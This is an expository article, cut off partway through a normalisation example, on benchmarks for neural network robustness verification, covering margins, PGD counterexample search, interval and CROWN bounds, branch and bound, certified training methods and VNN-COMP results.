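# Benchmarks for neural network robustness verification: networks, perturbation radii, properties and the VNN-COMP instances

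## What a robustness verification instance consists of

Neural network robustness verification is the task of proving that a trained network gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. Researchers test verifiers, the programs that attempt these proofs, on benchmarks, which are published collections of networks, inputs and questions with a time limit on each question.

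Robustness verification is needed because accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how a network classifies slightly altered inputs. A network may classify an image correctly and then misclassify a copy that looks identical to a person. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that efficient algorithms can find such inputs, known as adversarial inputs or adversarial examples. However, failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) recall in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* several defences that looked successful when published but were later defeated by new attacks.

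Much of the present practice builds on work from 2017. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Tjeng and colleagues wrote the problem as a mixed integer program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and applied it to image classifiers, the largest of which had more than 100,000 units.

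### The classifier, the ball and the margin

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one output per class; the predicted class is the one with the largest output. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the input is 784 pixel brightnesses and there are ten outputs. Each layer between the input and the outputs computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and then applies a nonlinear function to each sum, most often ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

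A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to verify by hand, and it already shows why verifiers differ. Its outputs for classes 0 and 1 are:

y0 = 0.3

y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

At the input (0.5, 0.5) both ReLUs are zero, so y1 = 0 and the network's answer is 0. At any other input at most one ReLU is positive, and y1 is the distance between x1 and x2. The answer therefore stays 0 as long as x1 and x2 differ by less than 0.3. A verifier must calculate from the weights what a person can see immediately. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) explains several methods using a toy network of the same shape.

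Defining "close to a given input" requires a measure of distance. Most benchmarks use the l∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any single coordinate. The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i. This set is a box. For example, around (0.5, 0.5) with ε = 0.1, it is the square in which x1 and x2 both range from 0.4 to 0.6. For an image with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change independently by up to a tenth of the full range. Tjeng and colleagues also exclude points with pixel values outside the valid range.

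The margin is the correct class's output minus the largest other output. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, state local robustness in these terms. For a network f, an input x₀ and its correct class y, the margin at a point x is

μ(x) = f_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x),

and the network is robust at x₀ if and only if the minimum of μ(x) over the ε-ball is greater than zero. In the example μ(x) = 0.3 − |x1 − x2|. It equals 0.3 at the centre and is smallest at the corners (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), where it is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. The network is robust on this ball, with 0.1 to spare.

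Definitions differ on whether another output may tie with the correct one. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, require the correct output to be strictly the largest, whereas Bunel and colleagues allow ties. At ε = 0.15, the critical radius of this input, the minimum margin is exactly zero, so the example would pass under Bunel and colleagues' rule but fail under the stricter one. Exact ties are rare with trained weights, but benchmark writers still have to choose a rule.

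### The instance and the benchmark

An instance is one problem for a verifier to solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a property specification, a network and a timeout. The specification has a pre-condition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a post-condition, which describes the required outputs. For local robustness, the pre-condition contains the input and the radius, and the post-condition contains the correct class.

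| Part | A typical MNIST instance | The two-ReLU example |
|---|---|---|
| Network | A classifier with fixed weights | y0 and y1 as above |
| Input | One test image | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Class | The digit in the image | 0 |
| Radius | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.1 |
| Property | The digit's output exceeds the nine others on the whole ball | y0 > y1 on the whole square |
| Timeout | A few minutes | One second |

A benchmark is a set of related instances that verifiers run and organisers score as a group. Ladner and colleagues give the example of one MNIST classifier and 100 images, each with a timeout and possibly a different radius.

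The same format covers properties other than robustness. For ACAS Xu, a pre-condition can describe an intruder aircraft straight ahead and a post-condition can rule out certain advisories. Robustness is convenient for benchmarks because any labelled test image yields an instance, without an expert having to specify what the network should do.

### Unsat, sat, unknown and timeout

Verifiers answer "sat" or "unsat", as satisfiability solvers do, and newcomers tend to reverse the two meanings. The specification given to a verifier describes a counterexample, which Brix and colleagues describe as an input that meets the pre-condition and whose output violates the post-condition. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no such input exists, so the property holds and the instance is verified. "Sat" means that one exists, so the property fails and the instance is falsified.

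In the example, the verifier looks for x1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6 with y1 ≥ y0. None exist, so the correct answer is unsat. With ε = 0.2, the square grows to [0.3, 0.7] in each coordinate and contains (0.7, 0.3), where y1 = 0.4 exceeds y0 = 0.3, so the correct answer is sat.

A verification run can also end in two inconclusive ways, neither of which is evidence for or against robustness. The verifier reports "unknown" if its method finishes without a decision, and the run times out if it reaches the time limit first. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) represents every inconclusive outcome as 0, a proof as 1 and a counterexample as −1.

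A sat answer is easier to check than an unsat answer. The counterexample is a concrete input, and running the network on it once shows whether it works. An unsat answer covers infinitely many inputs and has no comparable witness. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. They showed that the problem is in NP because counterexamples are easy to check, and that it is as hard as any problem in NP because logical formulas can be encoded as networks. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case, and a naive treatment of n ReLUs examines 2ⁿ combinations of signs.

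A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) classifies an algorithm as sound and complete if it finds the exact minimum margin, and as sound but incomplete if it finds only a lower bound on that margin, because the property may be true or false when the lower bound is negative.

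Soundness and completeness describe an algorithm under ideal conditions. Tjeng and colleagues observe that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and resolves only some instances, although a longer limit lets it resolve more. Rounding errors can break soundness. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues say that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

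### Looking for a counterexample

The cheapest way to settle an instance is to find an input that breaks it. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at a point in the ball and repeats the step

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L(x))),

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, ∇L(x) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, α is the step size, and Π moves any coordinate that has left the ball back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues restart the search from many random points.

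The random start matters even in the small example. At the centre (0.5, 0.5), both ReLUs are at their kink, where common software sets the gradient to zero, so the search never moves. From (0.52, 0.47), the loss rises with x1 and falls with x2. With α = 0.05, the first step reaches (0.57, 0.42) and the second gives (0.62, 0.37), which Π moves back to (0.6, 0.4). The margin there is 0.1, the true minimum, so there is no counterexample to find. With ε = 0.2, the same search continues to (0.67, 0.32), where y1 = 0.35, and the instance is falsified.

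On real networks, PGD can fail to find the worst point. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) shows an image of an eight for which 200 steps of PGD from each of 10 random starts found no misclassification at ε = 0.1, but exhaustive search found a permitted perturbation that the network classified as a two. Tjeng and colleagues measured how often PGD misses such perturbations. At ε = 0.1, an MNIST classifier misclassified 4.11% of the test images under PGD, against an exact figure of 4.38%. For a network of the same architecture at ε = 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so PGD missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images.

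### Bounding the margin

A verifier proves robustness by computing a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball and showing that it is positive. Bound propagation computes this bound layer by layer.

Its simplest form is interval bound propagation, or IBP, which stores a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network. Gowal and colleagues write each interval as a centre and a half-width. A layer of weighted sums with weights W and constants b turns the centres μ into Wμ + b and the half-widths r into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU applies to both ends of its interval. In the example:

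1. Each input has centre 0.5 and half-width 0.1.
2. The sum x1 − x2 has centre 0 and half-width 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so it lies in [−0.2, 0.2]. The same holds for x2 − x1.
3. Each ReLU output lies in [0, 0.2].
4. Their sum y1 lies in [0, 0.4].
5. The margin is at least 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1.

The bound is correct but too loose to be useful. The true minimum is 0.1, but a lower bound of −0.1 does not rule out a counterexample, so a verifier with no other method must return "unknown". The bound becomes loose at step 4. For y1 to reach 0.4, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 0.2, which is impossible because one is the negative of the other. Interval arithmetic misses this because it handles each unit separately. Troxell and colleagues use the same weakness to build hard instances with pairs of ReLUs whose inputs depend on each other, since most verifiers based on such approximations begin by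 treating units independently. IBP is fast, though, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

Linear bounds keep more of the connection. They start from the limits l and u on the input z of each ReLU. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU passes its input through unchanged; if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. In either case it is linear on the ball and needs no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is unstable, and the verifier replaces it with straight lines above and below. The usual upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

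ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which bounds each activation function with lines and substitutes these backwards through the network to get a linear function of the inputs. A formula gives the minimum of this function over the perturbation ball.

In the example both ReLUs are unstable, with l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. The upper line is 0.2(z + 0.2)/0.4 = 0.5z + 0.1. Lower lines are not needed, since the margin subtracts both ReLUs. Substituting the two inputs gives

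y1 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.1 + 0.5(x2 − x1) + 0.1 = 0.2.

The terms in x1 and x2 cancel, so the margin is at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. This proves the property, and the bound is exact. Bounds for deeper networks are rarely exact, because each layer of approximations adds slack to the next. When Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete verifiers with exact results on small MNIST networks, the best guaranteed l∞ radius was less than half the true one.

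### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound closes the gap by dividing an undecided problem into cases. The survey *SoK* (2020) describes a verifier that stops with "verified" if the lower bound on the minimum margin is positive, and with "not verified" if an upper bound is zero or less. Otherwise, it splits the problem and bounds each part again.

The natural split in the example is on the sign of x1 − x2:

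- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then ReLU(x1 − x2) = x1 − x2. The input of the other ReLU is zero or negative, so its output is 0. Hence y1 = x1 − x2 ≤ 0.2, and the margin is at least 0.1.
- If x1 − x2 < 0, the roles are exchanged, y1 = x2 − x1 ≤ 0.2, and the margin is again at least 0.1.

The two cases cover the whole square, and the answer is unsat. The argument depends on using the condition x1 − x2 ≥ 0 for both ReLUs. If a verifier fixes one ReLU but still uses the interval [−0.2, 0.2] for x2 − x1, it gets y1 ≤ 0.4 again, and the split does not tighten the bound. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a limitation of earlier bound propagation and adds parameters that carry the split conditions through the linear bounds. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won VNN-COMP in 2021.

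A verifier can also split the input region, as Bunel and colleagues do in some of their algorithms. If it cuts the square into four quarters, plain intervals give y1 ≤ 0.2 in each quarter, which suffices. Input splitting suits an ACAS Xu network, which has only five inputs. For a 784-pixel image, halving every pixel range would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split unstable ReLUs instead.

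Branch and bound is complete because the network is linear on each remaining piece once every unstable ReLU has a fixed sign. The number of pieces can double with every split, so in practice the number of instances a verifier finishes in time depends on the quality of its bounds. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also describes current practice as using incomplete bounds inside a complete branch-and-bound search.

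### Why verifiers need shared instances

Running times are the main evidence of how well verifiers perform, because we know from worst-case theory only that all of them can be slow. These times depend so heavily on the instance that comparing two verifiers is meaningless unless both are run on the same one.

A verification instance must specify the network's weights as well as its architecture, so that two verifiers receive the same network, because training affects how long verification takes. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier at ε = 0.1 on two MNIST classifiers that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, and differed only in their training. The mean time per image was 3.5 seconds for the classifier that training left with an average of 121 unstable ReLUs, and 136 seconds for the one left with 546.

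The choice of input and radius matters at least as much. On a single ACAS Xu network at radius 0.1, Reluplex needed 863 seconds to prove robustness at one input and 14,560 seconds at another. Reducing the radius to 0.01 cut the time for the slower input to 6 seconds. At a third input, the answer changed from sat at radius 0.05 to unsat at 0.025. An author who chooses the inputs and radii and reports only an average could make almost any verifier look fast.

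The last parts of an instance are the time limit and the machine. Bunel and colleagues gave every method two hours per property, 20 GB of memory and one core of the same processor model. On 188 ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours, while their best branch-and-bound method solved 98.40% within one hour. The branch-and-bound method matched Reluplex's total in roughly a hundredth of the time. The gap between the two methods therefore depends on the time limit, and a percentage of solved instances means little without it.

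In the first VNN-COMP, in 2020, the teams ran their tools on common instances but used their own computers, which had between 4 and 40 processors and between 16 and 756 GB of memory. Brix and colleagues judge the reported results incomparable for that reason. From 2021 the organisers ran every entry themselves, on rented machines of equal cost. Brix and colleagues also note that researchers who introduce a method together with a new benchmark may have spent more effort tuning their own tool to that benchmark than tuning the tools they compare it with.

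## Choosing and training the network

A benchmark first needs a network, and the network's training can affect verification time more than its architecture does. Tjeng and colleagues timed verification on two MNIST classifiers with identical architecture. The faster one to verify was trained with a method of Wong and Kolter, which uses a guaranteed bound to make robustness easier to prove. The slower one was trained adversarially with PGD, which also aims at robustness but not at making it provable.

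### How the weights loosen or tighten the bounds

Bound propagation loses precision at unstable ReLUs. If the input of a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the usual upper line lies furthest above the true function at zero, where the gap is

−lu/(u − l).

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 the gap is 0.1, and with l = −2 and u = 2 it is 1. A stable ReLU has no gap. Training can therefore make verification easier by leaving fewer unstable ReLUs or by narrowing the intervals of the rest. Fewer unstable ReLUs also mean fewer splits for branch and bound.

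Ordinary training does nothing to keep the intervals narrow. With a common random initialisation, the weights in a layer with 250 inputs average roughly 0.07 in absolute value. IBP then turns a half-width of r on every input into 250 × 0.07 × r = 17.5r on each output. Even if each ReLU halves its interval, six such layers widen the intervals by a factor of more than 400,000. The true outputs vary far less because positive and negative weights largely cancel, but interval arithmetic ignores this cancellation. CROWN's linear bounds preserve part of it and lose more with every unstable ReLU.

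Unstable ReLUs make a network harder to verify even when its function stays the same. Ladner and colleagues describe ReluSplitter, a tool that takes an existing instance and rewrites its network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons. A simple identity shows that this is possible. If z is positive on the whole ball, then ReLU(z) = z, and for any number t

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

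If t lies inside the range of z, the right-hand side replaces one stable ReLU with two unstable ones. Every input still gives the same output, so whether the property holds doesn't change, but a verifier has more to approximate.

### Standard and adversarial training

Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the unperturbed training images. With two classes and margin m, this loss is L = log(1 + e^(−m)). In the two-ReLU example the margin at the centre is 0.3, so the loss is 0.554. The loss does not depend on any other point in the ball, and training does not control the number of unstable ReLUs. A network trained this way often has an adversarial example close to a test image, which PGD finds in a fraction of a second. When no adversarial example exists, the verifier's bounds are usually too loose to prove this unless the network or the radius is very small.

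Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, minimises the worst loss on the ball instead:

minimise over the weights the average of max L(f(x′), y), with x′ ranging over the ε-ball around x.

PGD finds an approximate worst point x_adv, and the training loss is L_adv = L(f(x_adv), y). In the example, PGD finds the corner with margin 0.1, which gives L_adv = 0.644. Networks trained on this loss resist attacks much better than ordinary ones. However, L_adv can underestimate the worst loss but never overestimate it, and it contains no term for the bounds a verifier later computes. Tjeng and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier accordingly had more than four times as many unstable ReLUs as the one trained with Wong and Kolter's bound.

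Networks of this kind are a good source of hard instances because attacks and quick proofs both often fail on them. They need not be large. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, trained with a variant of PGD. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the benchmark's properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that runs PGD and then computes CROWN-style bounds without splitting, proved 161.

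### Training on a guaranteed bound

Certified training replaces the underestimate with an overestimate. Let z_k be a guaranteed lower limit, over the whole ball, on the correct class's output minus the output of class k. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, compute the cross-entropy from these limits:

L_ver = log(1 + Σ over k ≠ y of e^(−z_k)).

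The true worst-case loss always lies between L_adv and L_ver. In the example, IBP gives a limit of −0.1, so L_ver = 0.744. CROWN gives a limit of 0.1, so L_ver = 0.644, which is the exact worst-case loss. The methods below differ mainly in how they compute the limits.

Wong and Kolter replace each unstable ReLU with the triangle between its graph and the upper line, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual program gives a valid bound, and one backward pass through the network computes such a solution. Every unstable ReLU loosens the bound, so training that lowers L_ver also tends to stabilise ReLUs or narrow their input intervals.

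DiffAI, which Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced in 2018, propagates a set of values through the network and differentiates the resulting loss. The set can be a box, as in IBP, or a zonotope, which is a centre plus multiples of shared error terms that each range from −1 to 1. In the example, a zonotope represents x1 − x2 as 0.1e₁ − 0.1e₂ and x2 − x1 as −0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂, so the shared terms preserve the fact that one is the negative of the other.

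IBP uses boxes only and gives the loosest bounds of the group. Even so, methods based on it currently produce the best results, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Verifying a network with IBP and training it with IBP are different tasks, since training can change the weights until the loose bound is good enough. Suppose that training may adjust a factor w in the example:

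y1 = w · ReLU(x1 − x2) + w · ReLU(x2 − x1).

At ε = 0.1 the smallest margin is 0.3 − 0.2w, and the IBP bound is 0.3 − 0.4w. The network is robust for every w below 1.5, but IBP can prove this only for w below 0.75. Minimising the IBP loss therefore pushes w lower than robustness requires. The resulting network is easy to prove robust, but it responds less to the difference between x1 and x2, which may cause it to misclassify other inputs.

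The very wide intervals of an untrained network make the IBP loss unstable at the start. Gowal and colleagues therefore train on

κ · L + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

lowering κ from 1 to 0 while the radius grows from zero to its final value. This originally took hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) shortened the schedule with smaller initial weights, batch normalisation (which rescales the values inside the network) and extra penalty terms. Some later work dropped the gradual change in κ, a mistake according to Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, whose best IBP and CROWN-IBP networks relied on it.

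CROWN-IBP computes the bounds inside the network with IBP and uses CROWN only for the final margin. The loss is again L_ver, but the bounds are tighter than IBP alone gives and take less computation than running CROWN at every layer. During training, a second weight, β, can shift the loss from CROWN-IBP bounds back to plain IBP bounds. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos found that higher final values of β worked better at ε = 2/255 and values near zero worked better at 8/255.

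*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) computes the set of possible outputs for a set of inputs and gives each possible output its own gradient, so training can shrink the output set directly. The method uses zonotopes, which keep some of the dependencies between neurons that IBP discards, and propagates them in batches on a graphics processor.

### Mixed losses

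Some methods combine adversarial search with guaranteed bounds, to avoid both the loose proofs of adversarial training and the heavy restrictions of IBP. An early one, by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), adds a ReLU-stability penalty to the adversarial loss. For a ReLU with input limits l and u, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l · u).

The product lu is negative for an unstable ReLU and positive when both limits have the same sign, so lowering the penalty moves the interval away from zero. In the example, l = −0.2 and u = 0.2 give a penalty of −0.744. Adding a constant −0.3 to the ReLU's input moves the interval to [−0.5, −0.1] and lowers the penalty to −0.782. The ReLU is now stable, but it outputs zero on the whole ball, so it no longer helps distinguish inputs there. Xiao and colleagues reported that ReLU stability made verification 4 to 13 times faster, in addition to the speedup from setting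 many weights to zero.

COLT, which Balunović and Vechev presented in 2020, runs the adversarial search inside the network. It begins with ordinary adversarial training, then freezes the first layer and computes a convex enclosure of the values the layer can output. PGD searches this enclosure for the point with the highest loss, and the remaining layers train on that point. COLT then freezes the next layer and repeats these steps. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the trained network reached a clean accuracy (the share of unaltered test images classified correctly) of 78.4% and a verified accuracy of 60.5%.

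SABR, published by Müller, Eckert and colleagues in 2023, applies IBP to a smaller box. The box's radius is a fraction τ of ε, and PGD determines its position. In the example, with τ = 0.5, a box of radius 0.05 around (0.55, 0.45) contains the worst corner (0.6, 0.4). On this box x1 − x2 is never negative, both ReLUs are stable, and IBP gives the exact margin of 0.1. Because the loss no longer bounds the worst case over the full ball, a verifier still has to check the trained network at the full radius ε.

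MTL-IBP, from De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024), simply averages the two losses:

L_MTL-IBP = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv,

where L_ver comes from IBP and L_adv from PGD. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives IBP training. With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 0.5 × 0.744 + 0.5 × 0.644 = 0.694. A smaller α puts less pressure on the weights, which generally improves clean accuracy and leaves looser bounds.

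Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos retrained CIFAR-10 networks with published settings for four of these methods. They measured the share of test images that CROWN could prove robust and the share that withstood an attack. The difference is the share that neither of these fast methods settles, which branch and bound would have to decide.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Proved by CROWN | Withstood attack | Undecided |
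|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% | 4.29% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% | 3.85% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% | 17.77% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% | 18.67% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% | 3.30% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 46.83% | 33.13% | 35.68% | 2.55% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 51.67% | 34.47% | 38.77% | 4.30% |
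| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% | 5.73% |

At 2/255, the mixed losses leave more than four times as many undecided images as IBP does. Complete verification proves many of these images robust. For the original MTL-IBP network, it raised verified accuracy from 51.35% to 63.24% at this radius, but by less than one percentage point at 8/255. An MTL-IBP network at a small radius therefore provides many instances that separate good branch-and-bound verifiers from simple ones, while an IBP-trained network provides few. The Challenging Certified Training benchmark of 2026 uses MTL-IBP networks for this reason.

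### Clean accuracy against provability

Training a network so that its robustness can be proved lowers its accuracy. Conventionally trained convolutional networks commonly classify more than 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and all the networks in the table above fall well below that. The drop in accuracy also depends on how well each method was tuned, which makes published comparisons unreliable.

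CTBench, a library and benchmark for certified training by Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), addressed this with a grid search of up to 250 settings per method. It usually favoured verified accuracy, sometimes with considerably lower clean accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead searched for the whole range of good compromises between clean and verified accuracy, trying 300 settings per method for each dataset and radius. They used CNN7, a convolutional network that is now the standard architecture in this field, and checked the networks they selected with α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives clean and then verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255. The last column shows the networks they compared with CTBench's.

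| Training | Earlier papers | CTBench | Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |

CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of clean accuracy and nearly four points of verified accuracy over its CTBench result, with no change to the method. Poor tuning had caused much of its apparent inferiority to newer methods. At 8/255, CTBench's figures are still competitive. Its MTL-IBP network had 54.28% clean and 35.41% verified accuracy, compared with 54.18% and 35.27% in the newer study, and the other methods also ended near 35% verified accuracy. Researchers have made little progress at this radius since the first IBP methods.

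Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos did the same to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At a radius of 2/255, every compromise found this way was worse than at least one found by tuning on the test set. They also trained each method with three random seeds, and the standard deviation reached half a percentage point, so smaller differences between two published networks mean little.

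A training recipe cannot replace published weights, because retraining on graphics processors can give a noticeably different network even from the same random seed. It still helps to state the loss, the tuning procedure and the training radius, which may differ from the radius in the property.

### The CORA benchmark

The CORA benchmark in VNN-COMP comes close to a controlled experiment on training. A team at the Technical University of Munich, which also develops a verifier called CORA, trained one fully connected architecture with seven hidden layers of 250 ReLUs on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They used standard, IBP and set-based training on each dataset, which produced nine networks. The MNIST networks have about 575,000 parameters each, and the SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks have about 1.1 million each. The benchmark has 180 instances and a total time budget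 of 1.5 hours, an average of 30 seconds per instance.

In 2026 the two best tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, each verified 25 instances and falsified 127. Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, verified one more, which left 27 that no tool decided. Ladner and colleagues list the outcome of every instance by number but do not name the network. The numbers of the 26 verified instances all differ by multiples of three, and the benchmark has 60 specifications for its 180 instances. Most likely, each group of three instances tests the same image on the three networks for its dataset. The following table counts the outcomes on that assumption.

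| Instances | Numbers 0, 3, 6, … | Numbers 1, 4, 7, … | Numbers 2, 5, 8, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 18 falsified, 2 undecided | 1 falsified, 19 undecided | 20 verified |
| 60–119 | 20 falsified | 20 falsified | 20 falsified |
| 120–179 | 19 falsified, 1 undecided | 18 falsified, 2 undecided | 6 verified, 11 falsified, 3 undecided |

If this reading is right, the first row covers three networks with the same architecture, tested on the same 20 images. α,β-CROWN proved one network robust on every image, taking one to two seconds per image. On another, no tool could prove robustness or find a counterexample for 19 of the 20 images. On the third, at least 18 images had counterexamples. It is not clear from the published results which training method produced the provably robust network, so crediting IBP or set-based training would be a guess. The network files in the benchmark's repository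 could show which method was used.

All 60 instances in the middle row had counterexamples, whichever network was involved, so they provide no evidence about how training affects proofs. They do inflate the number of instances that the tools solved.

Differences between verifiers were small by comparison. SuperSimple, which doesn't use branch and bound, verified 21 instances and falsified 126, five fewer in total than the winners. CORA also verified 21, each in about 0.2 seconds. A single pass of bound propagation is enough to prove most of the provable instances in this benchmark.

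A benchmark of certifiably trained networks is thus weak evidence about ordinary ones. If the organisers had used only instances 2, 5, 8 and so on up to 59, every good verifier would have scored close to 100%, but with only instances 1, 4, 7 and so on, which have the same architecture, every verifier would have scored close to zero. The ranking of tools can change too, because bounds that are fast but usually loose are enough for a network whose training made them tight, while other networks require strong branch and bound. Users who want to verify a network trained only for accuracy should look for results on networks trained the same way. Benchmark authors can help by including several training methods for each architecture and naming the network next to each result.

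### Architectures that verifiers can handle

A network's architecture also determines which tools can take part. The table covers six VNN-COMP benchmarks from 2026, when 13 tools entered. For each benchmark, it shows how many tools solved at least one instance, with α,β-CROWN's results for comparison. A low count can also mean that the instances were too hard or that a team chose not to enter.

| Architecture | Benchmark | Tools with a result | Verified / falsified / total by α,β-CROWN |
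|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | CORA | 11 | 25 / 127 / 180 |
| Convolutional | MetaRoom | 10 | 93 / 6 / 100 |
| Residual | CIFAR100 | 9 | 127 / 33 / 200 |
| Large convolutional with max pooling | VGGNet16 | 4 | 18 / 0 / 18 |
| Vision transformer | ViT | 6 | 123 / 0 / 200 |
| Binarised | Traffic signs | 3 | 0 / 36 / 45 |

Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs are the safest choice. A convolution is a weighted sum that reuses the same few weights across the image, so the bounds from the two-ReLU example also apply to it. A residual network also adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. A verifier that handles layers in sequence needs extra code for these connections. nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, gained some support for them only in 2026.

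Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input and apply the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into proportions. A verifier needs linear bounds for these operations as well. The ViT benchmark uses two simplified networks, with two and three layers and three attention heads each. They replace layer normalisation, which divides by a spread calculated from the current input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training and is therefore linear. They classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

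Moving away from ReLU networks can also make a verifier incomplete. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes PyRAT, a verifier that accepts recurrent networks and transformers but guarantees an eventual answer only for ReLU networks. On a transformer it may return "unknown" however long it runs.

Binarised networks restrict weights, activations or both to −1 and 1, which saves memory and energy. The sign function that produces these values has a single jump and zero gradient everywhere else, so the gradient gives PGD no direction to follow, and linear bounds around the jump are loose. In 2026 no tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign instances. The one network with only binary parameters was the least accurate of the three, at 81.54% on German signs against 96.45% for the best, although its input images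 were smaller.

A network can be too large for a tool that supports all of the network's operations. SobolBox, which searches for counterexamples by sampling, accepts any architecture because it treats the network as a black box, but its sampling method handles at most 21,201 inputs. VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, takes 150,528 inputs, too many for SobolBox.

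## Choosing the perturbation radius

Only the network has more influence than the perturbation radius on whether an instance is trivial, hard or infeasible to solve. Benchmark authors also get the radius wrong more often than any other setting, usually because they lose track of the scale of the inputs.

### Units, clipping and normalisation

Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Most verification papers divide these by 255, so pixels run from 0 to 1 and a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight brightness levels. Many networks require a second step, which subtracts the mean of the training images and divides by their standard deviation. Papers use "normalisation" for either step. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, describe networks that take images "normalized between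 0 and 1", meaning only the first step.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 pixel has a red value of 0.02 on the 0–1 scale, and ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314. The usual mean and standard deviation for the red channel are 0.4914 and 0.2023.

1. The ball allows values from 0.02 − 0.0314 = −0.0114 to 0.02 + 0.0314 = 0.0514.
2. No pixel can be darker than 0, so clipping leaves [0, 0.0514].
3. Normalising both ends gives (0 − 0.4914)/0.2023 = −2.429 and (0.0514 − 0.4914)/0.2023 = −2.175.

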